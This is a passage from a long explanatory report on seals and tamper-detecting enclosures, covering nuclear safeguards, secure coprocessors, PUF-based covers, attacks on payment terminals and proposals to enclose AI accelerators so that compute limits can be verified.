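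This calculation assumes that the inspector has an independent chance of detecting the attack on each seal. In practice, a host that has found one good attack will use it five times. An inspector who doesn't know the attack may well miss all five, leaving only the 42 per cent chance of detection from his measurements. If the host needs the contents of only one drum, measuring 10 drums gives the inspector a 10 per cent chance of catching the host.

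Cameras and seals can also fail together. Johnston and Warner regard the tamper-evident housing of a safeguards camera as another form of seal. A host that can open the housing unnoticed may be able to defeat the camera meant to record its attack on the seals. A layered system is therefore strongest when its layers have different weaknesses. Remeasuring the material is particularly valuable because it can reveal a loss even if the host has defeated every seal and camera.

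In January 2026 the agency was still seeking containment technology with "improved security and efficiency", faster detection of breaches in its unattended systems, and tools for planning random inspections. None of these was among its 17 top priorities for outside support.

### Whether seals have caught anyone

The IAEA publishes how many seals it has verified, but it does not appear to publish how many showed signs of tampering, how many it judged suspicious or how those cases ended. A total of 26,000 seals measures the agency's workload but not how many attacks it would have caught.

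In the best-known cases, states tampered with seals openly. In December 2002, North Korea cut IAEA seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and interfered with the cameras, then expelled the inspectors. The seals and cameras had some value because they made it hard to restart the site quietly. But North Korea didn't try to open a seal and restore it unnoticed, so the case doesn't show whether a host could.

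There appears to be no public case in which the agency caught a state that had opened and restored a seal, or later learned that it had missed such a case. States may rarely try, perhaps because they fear being caught, or some may have succeeded undetected, or the agency may have handled cases confidentially. The lack of known cases is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

The agency could learn more from a blind trial of its own examiners during their normal work. If it already runs such trials, it has not widely publicized the results. Its 2026 list includes better statistical methods for assessing verification performance, including the probability of detection.

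In the year to June 2025, the IAEA's electronic seals, digital cameras, measuring instruments and unattended monitors exceeded 99.9 per cent availability, which the agency defines as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses. This figure doesn't measure how well the seals resist tampering. If a host opened an electronic seal and restored it so well that it went on reporting normally, that would count as a use without a failure. The figure also doesn't cover the metal cap seal or its non-electronic replacement.

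Reliability does help security in one way, by making it harder for a host that has tampered with an electronic seal to blame the missing signal on a fault. If the agency's equipment fails only once in 1,000 uses, inspectors have good reason to doubt a host whose seals keep breaking down.

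## Enclosures that detect tampering with chips

A secure enclosure protects a secret key inside a computer and can destroy the key when someone breaks in. The anti-evidence seals developed at Los Alamos work in a similar way, but an inspector has to read them in person. A computer can use its key to respond to a query sent over a network, so an inspector can check it remotely.

### How a key shows that nobody has opened the device

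*Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into an ordinary computer and went on sale in August 1997. A secure coprocessor is a small computer that should run its software correctly even when the person holding it is hostile. The paper gives the example of electronic cash, where an owner who can alter the card that stores their balance can create money.

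The card proves that it is genuine with a pair of keys:

1. At the end of manufacture, the card generates the pair from its own random numbers. It keeps the private key and gives out the public one.
2. The factory signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine, untampered card.
3. Later, anyone can ask the card to sign a message and check the signature against the certificate.
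4. If someone breaks in, the card erases the private key and can no longer sign.

Smith and Weingart list four conditions that must hold for a valid signature to be good evidence: the key was secret when the card created it, the card was genuine at that moment, nobody has since broken the cryptography, and the card's software has not leaked the key. If any of these fails, a valid signature could come from an attacker's laptop. A customer who distrusts the manufacturer can open a few cards to check what is inside, and can have the others replace their keys after delivery.

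IBM's engineers chose this method because they didn't trust tamper evidence. They feared that an attacker could open, modify and reassemble a card well enough to fool "even trained analysts". The customer who unpacks the card usually can't examine it forensically, and may be the attacker. The manufacturer could examine it, but might not want to be liable for a wrong verdict.

A missing signature is much harder to interpret. Cold storage or a badly handled battery change also makes the card erase its key. An untouched card that has lost its key this way looks the same as one that somebody has opened, altered and carefully put back together. Smith and Weingart call telling the two apart "basically unsolvable", because a dedicated attacker can see and copy everything left in the card. They designed a procedure for reviving erased cards, with a new certificate that warned of the card's history,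 but IBM's support team decided not to offer it, so customers lost a working card with each false alarm.

### The battery-backed mesh

The 4758's main sensor is a mesh of fine conductors. Engineers wrapped several layers of it around the electronics like gift wrap and brought the cable out between the folds, which left no opening for a connector. They then embedded the package in resin. The conductors are nonmetallic and closely resemble the resin, which makes them hard to find and avoid. A circuit inside monitors the mesh for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, including accidental contact between layers.

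The private key sits in memory that loses its contents when the power is cut. A small battery keeps the memory and the monitoring circuit running when the host computer is off. When the circuit detects an intrusion, it connects the memory's power line to ground, which erases the key without using the processor. The card can store much more data outside this memory in encrypted form, because erasing the key makes that data unreadable.

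An attacker could also try to stop the erasure from working. Extreme cold and ionising radiation can make memory hold its contents without power, so the card has sensors for both and erases the key early. It also treats excessive voltage and dangerous heat as tampering. Memory that stores the same value for years can keep a faint imprint of it, so the software regularly inverts the stored bits.

Smith and Weingart reported that they could not defeat their own design, the 4758, though they also wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists. An inventor's failure to break his own device is weak evidence, but outsiders also examined this one. In November 1998, it became the first product certified at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the United States standard at the time. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson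 also analysed the 4758 and found that it provided good security against physical attack.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

The top level of the current standard, FIPS 140-3, requires an envelope that detects and responds to tampering. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, it also requires protection against attacker-induced faults and features that keep the device safe outside its normal operating conditions. At the third level, a manufacturer can pass a test of how the device behaves in such conditions instead of including those features.

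*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3, 2019), from the United States standards agency NIST, contains almost none of the physical detail and refers readers to the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. ISO/IEC published a new edition in February 2025. Manufacturers hire accredited laboratories to do the testing. Older certificates under FIPS 140-2 moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, and NIST tells agencies not to buy from that list.

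A certificate shows that a laboratory checked a particular device, with a defined boundary, against the requirements for its level. NIST states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The levels are qualitative, so a buyer can't work out from a certificate how many hours or dollars a successful attack would take.

Devices certified at the same level can also differ a lot. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) compared two modules certified at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-2. In IBM's 4765, a successor to the 4758, the finest layer of the mesh had conductors at most 0.3 millimetres apart, and the layout varied between devices. Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module had a far simpler mesh, with 1-millimetre spacing and a single loop. The Atalla was certified at both level 3 and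 level 4, and the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its secrets outside a set temperature range.

NIST's standard also makes the operator of a device responsible for ensuring that its security is sufficient for the owner of the information. This suits a government office protecting its own files, but in treaty monitoring the operator is the host, who may be trying to extract the key.

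### Batteries, shipping and repairs

Battery-backed protection has to start in the factory and run continuously, including in lorries and aircraft, where the device may get much colder, hotter or more shaken than it ever will in a computer room. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers typically send such devices by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the 4765 for operation only between 10°C and 35°C.

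The batteries add weight, need maintenance and rule out long storage, because the key is lost when a battery runs flat. The Atalla module used two batteries on its main board and eight more on an expansion card. The special materials in a good mesh may come from only one supplier. Repair is impossible by design, since the sensors cannot distinguish a technician who opens the enclosure from an attacker.

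A buyer can accept these drawbacks for a few dozen devices that guard a bank's keys, but the drawbacks grow with the number of devices. If 1 per cent of 10,000 devices lost their keys each year through cold, shocks or battery faults, the owner would have to replace 100 devices a year. Anyone relying on the devices to detect cheating would also have to resolve 100 suspicious cases with little evidence.

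Staat and colleagues mention an unusual proposal to spin the protected computer at more than 500 revolutions per minute so that an attacker can't easily reach it.

### Making the key from the enclosure

Because a battery is needed mainly to preserve a stored key and guard it, a device that stored no key could do without one. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2018), in *B-TREPID*, built an envelope on this principle, using a physical unclonable function (PUF). The envelope contains a mesh of electrodes. Wherever two electrodes cross, they can hold a tiny electric charge, and their capacity to do so, called capacitance, varies slightly with random differences in manufacture. The device calculates its key from these capacitances:

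1. In the factory, a circuit inside the envelope measures the capacitances and turns them into a key. It encrypts the device's software and secrets with the key, then discards the key.
2. While the device is off, it contains only encrypted data and some extra data for correcting small measurement errors.
3. At start-up, the circuit checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits, measures the capacitances again, corrects the errors and recalculates the key. It can then decrypt the software.
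4. While the device is running, the circuit keeps measuring. If it detects an intrusion, it erases the decrypted secrets.

Damaging the mesh while the device is off changes the capacitances, which destroys the information needed to recreate the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring such enclosures to avoid the complications of batteries.

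The key has to come from the enclosure and not just from a chip inside it. Many chips contain their own PUFs, but a device with authentic chips can still be compromised through changes elsewhere, as *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) points out. A chip's fingerprint proves which chip it is, but doesn't reveal whether somebody has attached a wire to the circuit board next to it.

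Removing the battery also gives the attacker more time. A battery-backed mesh is always active, but a PUF enclosure senses nothing while it is off. A host could work on an unpowered device for months, and it could detect the damage only at the next start-up.

### Why tolerance competes with sensitivity

Electronic noise changes a capacitance reading from one moment to the next, and temperature and age shift it more slowly. The key must be exactly the same every time, so the circuit divides the range of possible readings into intervals and uses only the number of the interval that the reading falls in, much like rounding a height to the nearest 10 centimetres.

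Immler and colleagues set the width of an interval with this formula:

width = (2 × 3.29 × noise) + (2 × drift)

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of repeated readings, and "drift" is the largest shift the designers expect from temperature. The factor 3.29 makes the interval cover about 99.9 per cent of the noise. On their measuring scale, the noise was 39 points after averaging ten readings and the drift was up to 130 points, so the width is about 257 + 260 = 517 points.

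Suppose a reading starts in the middle of its interval. Damage changes the key only if it shifts the reading by more than half the width. The table shows what happens as the designers allow for more drift:

| Drift allowed | Width of interval | Shift needed to change the key | Information from each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 257 points | about 130 points | 5.2 bits |
| 130 points | 517 points | about 260 points | 4.2 bits |
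| 400 points | 1,057 points | about 530 points | 3.1 bits |

Allowing for the measured drift doubles the damage an attacker can do to one spot without changing its contribution to the key. Allowing for 400 points doubles it again. Wider intervals also leave fewer possible values for each reading, which makes the key easier to guess.

The designers then have to decide how many wrong readings to correct. In the temperature tests, typically no more than three to five readings out of 128 were wrong. But an error-correcting code that can repair five readings changed by heat can also repair five changed by a drill, which could hide the tampering. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this conflict a "dilemma". Seal inspectors face much the same trade-off, but an enclosure's designers have to settle it in advance for every device.

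### Tests of the prototype

For their 2019 paper, Immler and colleagues made 115 covers from ordinary flexible circuit board, which many factories can produce. Each was about 14 centimetres square and had 16 electrodes crossing 16 others. The circuit compared neighbouring crossings in pairs, which gave 128 readings in about 0.4 seconds. The readings varied between covers by far more than the noise. Under ideal conditions, each cover could supply about 665 bits of information, more than enough for a strong key.

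The team tested three covers between −20°C and 60°C, and the intervals were wide enough for the changes. They also put covers through repeated cycles of heat and humidity. Most readings then returned to within 30 points of their original values, but some at the folded edges did not, which the team attributed to the covers being loose instead of fixed in resin. They did not put the measuring circuit through this ageing test. The results are promising for the material, but they don't show how often a finished device would fail to start after five years in a computer room.

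In the attack tests, the team measured how much of the key a hole would destroy. They used min-entropy, a cautious measure of how hard something is to guess. An attacker missing 20 bits needs up to about a million guesses.

| Damage to the cover | Readings changed, out of 128 | Part of the key lost |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole, no repair | at least 23 | 80 bits |
| A much larger hole, then repaired | 18 | 62 bits |
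| One 0.3 mm hole, then repaired | 8 | about 28 bits |

The cover performed very well when the damage was not repaired. A hole a third of a millimetre wide changed at least 23 readings, and 47 on one cover. No practical computer could guess 80 missing bits.

Repairs made a large difference. After the team repaired a small hole in a place chosen using inside knowledge, an attacker would be missing only about 28 bits of the key, which a computer could easily guess in roughly 200 million tries. The team concedes that the missing bits would then no longer protect the device. They had also made the larger hole easier to repair by doing some of the work before fitting the cover. But the attacker would still need all the other readings, and the team didn't know how anyone could get them through such a small hole.

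A second measurement, of each capacitance by itself instead of the difference between neighbours, still showed clear signs of both repaired holes and would have raised an alarm at start-up. This alarm is weaker protection than a lost key, because it depends on a chip checking the result and responding. The team switched off some of the automatic checks for their tests. They thought an attacker would find it very difficult to do this from outside, but they didn't test it.

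The study is unusually open about its limits and reports numbers that others can use to check its reasoning. However, the designers tested their own prototype, using seven kinds of attack, all based on drilling. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140-2 Level 3, not Level 4, and wrote that better materials would make repairs harder.

A cover's readings can also drift as it ages. Immler and colleagues suggest that if they drift too far, the owner can measure the cover again and create a new key. Someone would then have to confirm that the readings had changed because of age and not a repaired hole. IBM faced this problem with its erased cards and chose not to restore them.

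### The certified payment terminals

The best-known public failure involves the terminals where shoppers insert a bank card and type a PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two widely used models that had passed an extensive certification process. They found practical, cheap attacks on both that exposed card details and PINs.

Drimer and colleagues found that the terminals' individual protections mostly worked as intended, but that the designers had combined them badly. The card and terminal exchanged data without encryption, according to the University of Cambridge's project page, and part of the path between them was outside the tamper protection, so an attacker could copy the data without triggering the sensors. The designers had assumed that everything worth stealing was inside the protected area. Because the attack didn't break into that area,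 the terminal would not have erased its keys and would still have passed a check that relied on them.

ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes Drimer and colleagues as writing that the attack on the terminals needed only a few everyday items and, with practice, took minutes. It should have cost at least $25,000. This is close to what the Los Alamos team found for ordinary seals, although the terminals had active sensors and were certified.

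The certifiers missed this partly because it's easier to test parts than a whole. A laboratory can confirm that a switch responds when someone lifts the lid and that a mesh responds when someone cuts it, without tracing the PIN's path through the device to check that all of it is protected.

Certifiers also have to predict how much effort an attack will take. Immler and colleagues explain that under one common scheme, evaluators award points for that effort, and a device passes if the total is high enough. They accept that some attack will always be possible. The score depends on the best attack the evaluators can think of, so an evaluator who overlooks a simple attack will give a weak device a high score.

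Drimer and colleagues also blamed incentives. A manufacturer that pays for an evaluation wants a certificate, and a laboratory with a reputation for finding awkward problems may lose customers. Shoppers, who bear some of the risk, don't choose the terminal or the laboratory. Secrecy makes it harder for others to find mistakes. Immler and colleagues note that the detailed test requirements for payment devices were officially available only under a non-disclosure agreement. After reporting the problem in November 2007, the Cambridge team put questions to the payment industry's British association, the intelligence agency GCHQ, Visa and the two manufacturers, one of which, Ingenico, didn't reply.

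The study shows that the cost of an attack can differ from the certified figure by a factor of hundreds or more, and that an intact key is evidence only about the area the sensors cover. It can't show how often certified devices fail, because it covers only two models from 2008. Payment terminals are also cheap products that need an opening for customers' cards, which a bank's key-storage device doesn't need.

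### Watching a whole computer with radio waves

Wrapping a mesh round a small card is hard, and wrapping a server is harder because it needs cables and moving air. Staat and colleagues tried using radio waves instead. Two antennas inside a metal case send and receive a signal across a wide range of frequencies. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the pattern that arrives. The system compares each pattern with a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

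The team used a robot to insert metal needles through hundreds of prepared holes. In an empty box, they could detect needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres once inserted 16 millimetres deep. They then tested a working server, where fans and temperature changes also disturbed the signal. Before the test, the system recorded 300 normal patterns and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that varied most. The test lasted ten days, and the processors alternated between idle and fully loaded.

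Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, repeated the approach in a desktop computer, using a thinner needle at a shallower depth. They also tried a much narrower frequency band, because a signal spread over 7 gigahertz may break radio regulations.

| Test | Range of frequencies | Positions tested | Needles detected with no false alarms |
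|---|---|---|---|
| Server, laboratory instrument | 7 GHz | 117 | 114 to 116 (97–99%) |
| Server, radio chips costing under $5 each | 5.5 GHz | 117 | 90 to 108 (77–92%) |
| Desktop computer, laboratory instrument | 7 GHz | 250 | 250 (100%) |
| Desktop computer, laboratory instrument | 0.02 GHz | 250 | 57 (23%) |

These are the clearest published detection rates for any device in this field. But there were no false alarms partly because both teams set the threshold after taking the measurements, just high enough that no normal reading crossed it. A real system has to fix its threshold beforehand, so later normal readings may cross it.

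The trial was also short, covering one server for ten days. Even if the team had fixed the threshold in advance, the true rate could still be nearly one false alarm every three days. If alarms erase keys, an owner of 1,000 servers would need a rate thousands of times lower. Staat and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the effects of cold, humidity and shocks during shipping.

The server's detection rates also leave out part of the machine. The robot could reach 170 positions, but the team tested only the 117 in the area that the antennas covered well. If the system had missed every needle at the other 53, its overall detection rate would have been only about 67 per cent. The team says that extra antennas could cover more of the case, and that a designer would have to identify and protect the sensitive parts. In one payment terminal, for example, the sensors worked but did not cover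 the right place.

Like the mesh, the radio system needs a battery, because the server has to treat any loss of power as a possible break-in. But a technician can open the case for repairs, close it and record a new reference, which the mesh doesn't allow. This is an advantage for expensive equipment, though it again depends on trusting whoever resets the system.

Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker couldn't work out how to imitate the normal radio pattern. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues thought a determined attacker might do so by building or simulating a copy of the computer. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors that can each switch between two states, so the device can keep changing its radio pattern. An attacker who doesn't know the current setting can't tell which pattern to imitate. The panel also improved detection in the narrow band. With 50 random settings, the share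 of needles missed at one frequency ranged from 36 to 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the original fixed setting.

Sixty-four two-state reflectors have about 18 billion billion possible settings, but the device needs a reference measurement for each setting it uses. If the manufacturer records 100 measurements, an attacker who has copied the machine only has to prepare for 100 patterns. The Time Trap seal had a similar weakness because its long key produced only a two-letter answer.

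### Harder to defeat, or less tested?

No independent team appears to have published attack tests on a range of current enclosures comparable to the Los Alamos tests of seals. Staat and colleagues knew of no public, successful real-world attack on a state-of-the-art hardware security module, the kind of device banks use to store their keys. They also noted that public sources are sparse because companies do most of the design and testing, and many manufacturers keep their methods secret. The 2026 research on PUFs that Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi survey is mainly about identifying chips.

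A well-made enclosure is probably much harder to defeat than a seal. An attacker who tears an adhesive seal can try to repair it before the inspector arrives, but cutting a battery-backed mesh erases the key within a fraction of a second, and repairing the mesh won't restore it. The attacker also has to get past several hidden layers without knowing which sensors are active. Even Immler and colleagues, who had designed the cover they attacked and could switch off its defences, needed several attempts to carry out some of their attacks as planned.

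This reasoning applies to attacks on the mesh, but the payment terminals failed elsewhere. Other researchers have also found ways round protections that manufacturers thought adequate. Staat and colleagues cite a team that reached a chip's circuits from its unprotected back. In each case, the attackers looked for a route the designers hadn't considered, as the Los Alamos team did. The best modules have protected valuable secrets for decades, so the lack of public attacks on them is some evidence of their strength. The evidence would be stronger if many skilled people had tried to break them and published their failures.

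An enclosure's greatest advantage over a seal is that a failed attack usually destroys what the attacker wanted, so a thief who needs the key from one particular device gets one try. This advantage is much weaker against a host that owns 1,000 identical devices, because the host can sacrifice some to learn how they work and may not care which of the others it opens.

The host would have to explain any dead devices, but it could blame false triggers. Suppose that false triggers make 20 devices in 1,000 lose their keys in a typical year. The number will often vary by a few through chance, so 28 would not look very strange. The host could therefore make eight failed attempts to extract a key without attracting much attention. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, eight attempts give it a 34 per cent chance of extracting at least one key. If false triggers disabled only two devices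 a year, eight more would be obvious. Reducing false triggers therefore makes cheating easier to notice, as well as saving the owner money.

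## Proposals to seal AI chips for compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power needed to build and run it. Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips called AI accelerators, most of which Nvidia designs. According to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these chips appeal to regulators because large clusters draw too much power to hide easily, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to what it can do.

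The European Union's AI Act already uses such a number, putting extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. But regulators depend on the developers to report the figure honestly. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check it.

### Why a chip's report needs physical protection

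Rival states have a harder version of the same problem. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that a state won't restrict its own AI industry without good evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors with full access to a data centre could provide that evidence, but they would also see military and commercial secrets, and the states might not agree on whom to send.

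Petrie and colleagues therefore want to build the inspection into the chip. A chip could sign a statement that its owner trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules, such as running only with a current licence or only in an approved country.

All of this fails if the owner can alter the chip unnoticed. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, and every chip counts its operations and signs the total. An owner who can reset the counters halfway through can do twice the permitted work and still present genuine signatures. If the owner has copied the signing keys, they can produce a report without the chips. IBM's engineers made their secure card erase its key to guard against this danger.

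Inspectors could monitor data centres instead of relying on the chips, but only the data centres they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a tamper-proof chip that enforces the rules would still do so in a secret data centre. This is the main attraction of putting the protection on the chip, though the paper also warns of major technical challenges and serious trade-offs.

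### The FlexHEG proposal

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, based on an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned a three-part study of it. The technical part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure that protects both.

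In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, which can read it, encrypt it or block it. The accelerator's design can stay secret, but the guarantee processor's would be public, so that a suspicious state could pick finished chips at random and compare them with the published plans. The guarantee processor's rules could change only if enough of the agreed parties signed the update. To stop an owner from ignoring updates, the chip could shut down after, say, three months without one.

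Petrie and Aarne work through the example of counting the operations behind a model trained on many accelerators:

1. Each accelerator starts with its memory wiped and its count at zero.
2. Its guarantee processor counts the operations it performs.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches a log. The log lists every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
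4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count wherever an accelerator appears in both.

The log prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The log records 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Even with a million accelerators, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

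An owner could still try to get around the limit by stopping when a run reaches it, saving the half-trained model and feeding it back in later as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for incoming data, or delaying that data for some months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, an owner would need ten runs and more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

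The scheme works only if every guarantee processor is intact. An altered processor can leave its accelerator out of the log, making every total that depends on that accelerator's work too low.

### Which enclosure for which adversary

Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures based on tamper evidence, on a physical unclonable function (PUF) and on active tamper response:

| Enclosure | If someone opens it | Main drawback |
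|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Marks remain for an inspector to find | The owner can go on using the altered chip |
| PUF-based | The damage changes the key, so the chip can no longer sign reports or decrypt its data | Reacts slowly, and leaked firmware could get round it |
| Tamper-responsive | Sensors make it erase its keys or permanently disable the chip | Normally needs a battery, and a false alarm can destroy a working chip |

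The right choice depends on who might attack the chip and what they want:

| Purpose | Likely adversary | What the adversary might do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that wants to avoid detection | Have a few trusted employees alter a small number of chips |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state that wants to look compliant | Put hundreds of specialists on the problem, or plant a flaw during design or manufacture |
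| Enforcing a treaty | A state that openly breaks it | Have thousands of experts find a method and apply it to thousands or millions of chips |
| Protecting AI models from theft | A spy or a disloyal employee | Break into a single device |

Tamper evidence suits the first two purposes because the adversary loses if an inspector finds signs of tampering. A company that tampers also risks exposure by whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

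Marks on an enclosure won't deter a state that doesn't mind being caught, as North Korea showed when it openly cut the seals at Yongbyon. To enforce a rule against such a state, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can reach the guarantee processor. It might do this by blowing microscopic fuses, which would have to be part of the original chip design, or with a surge of voltage from a circuit that an engineer could add later.

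A PUF-based enclosure needs no battery but enforces rules less reliably. To stop an altered chip from running, the PUF's key has to unlock something the chip needs, such as its firmware (the built-in software that operates it). If one employee of the manufacturer leaked the unlocked firmware, a state could use it in all its altered chips. Petrie and Aarne add that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

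False alarms are expensive because the tamper response disables the chip. Petrie and Aarne say they should be rare but don't give a target rate. In a data centre with 100,000 separately enclosed chips, one false alarm per enclosure every 1,000 years would still disable about 100 chips a year. A state might also fear that a rival could trigger the response deliberately. To prevent anyone from doing this remotely, Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor.

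When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still thought that states could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures, though the time and money needed per device were unknown. Those amounts matter a great deal for enforcement. If a team needed a week to open each chip, 100 teams would free about 5,200 chips in a year, or roughly 5 per cent of a data centre with 100,000. They matter less for preventing model theft, because a spy may need to open only one chip.

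### Heat, data links and repairs

IBM's secure card is a small, low-power device. An AI accelerator gets much hotter, sends out far more data and works in a cluster that needs frequent repairs.

An Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small room heater, so a rack of 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts, not counting the other chips. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes that rack's successor, which is liquid-cooled and has 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators and 36 ordinary processors.

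The enclosure can fit between the chip and its cooler, but then it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to get through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and checking the foam's shape with radio waves. For liquid cooling, they suggest a sealed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. They don't report tests of either idea. Temperature changes also make a tamper sensor's readings drift, and allowing for this drift made the sensor in Immler and colleagues' cover less sensitive to damage.

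Data has to cross the wall as well. The guarantee processor can protect it by encrypting it, but this takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden like this:

share of computing power = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ operations the chip can perform per second

They assume about 75 operations per byte. Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator than the B200, can perform about 1,980 trillion simple operations a second. Its links to neighbouring accelerators can carry 900 billion bytes a second, which at 75 operations per byte comes to 67.5 trillion operations a second, or about 3 per cent of the H100's capacity.

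| Data path on an H100 | Speed | Computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| To its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| To neighbouring accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| To the rest of the server and the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce this burden, but the links are also getting faster. Those between Blackwell Ultra accelerators carry 1,800 GB/s, twice as much as those between H100s.

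Nvidia has already done part of this work for its own security features. According to VentureBeat, the company's Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link between its 72 accelerators and 36 processors. The encryption protects data on the wires, which the payment terminals that Drimer and colleagues studied failed to do. However, it doesn't reveal whether someone has opened a chip's package, and a guarantee processor would need permission to read the encrypted data.

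A larger enclosure avoids some of these difficulties. If it surrounds a whole rack, the fastest links stay inside and the designers have more room for cooling, but technicians will have to open it more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have about two interruptions every 54 days. If one in ten required opening the rack, technicians would open each rack every eight or nine months, and a host could use any of those visits as cover for tampering.

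Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in each enclosure so that it can stay sealed after a few failures. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. But an intruder who gets into a rack-sized enclosure can reach all 72 accelerators at once.

### Chips already in use, and the time a replacement would take

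None of these measures protects the accelerators that companies have already bought. Those chips would need to be retrofitted with an enclosure, or inspectors would have to wait for them to become obsolete.

The wait might be shorter than it sounds, because the stock of chips is growing fast. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3 times a year. If every new chip from now on had an enclosure and nobody retired the old ones, the unprotected share of computing power would fall to about 19 per cent after two years and 8 per cent after three.

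But that 8 per cent would still equal the computing power of all of today's Nvidia chips. A state that secretly collected much of it could train models as large as today's biggest. Its chips would be too slow for it to keep up with the leaders, but might be fast enough for it to break a treaty that limits what anyone may train.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading accelerators. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites a similar estimate for on-chip metering, of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. He also points out that governments can impose such hardware only while a few companies make the best chips, and their dominance may not last that long.

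Equipment added to existing servers could be ready sooner, perhaps in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme for this, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure adapted from existing methods | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to study existing chips, 10–40 to design a new one |
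| Recording what the accelerators compute | About 24 person-years |
| Checking the records against the rules automatically | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

The estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including at most ten for the enclosure. That seems low for the part that protects all the others, but that figure covers only tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne would treat an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state as a separate project.

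They may also be too optimistic about existing methods. They propose adapting seals and cameras from nuclear monitoring, and acknowledge that some "cold-war seals" can apparently be broken. But in the paper they cite, the Los Alamos team defeated every seal, including ordinary commercial ones. Petrie and Aarne reply that tampering with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide, which is a stronger argument than any about seal quality.

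### Simpler measures and what they assume

Several proposals do without a special enclosure for each chip. They still depend on some physical protection:

| Measure | What it can show or limit | Physical protection it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras on racks and cabling | Whether someone has opened or rewired a rack | Inspectors can recognise a restored seal, and nobody has tampered with the cameras |
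| Site visits | Whether the declared chips are present | The owner can't move chips in or out just before a visit |
| Location checks | How far a chip can be from a trusted computer | The chip's secret key stays inside it |
| On-chip licences | Whether a chip may keep running | The owner can't alter the licence check or the clock |
| Network taps | What enters and leaves a data centre | There are no other cables or hidden transmitters |
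| Power meters | Roughly how much computing takes place | The meters cover the whole power supply |

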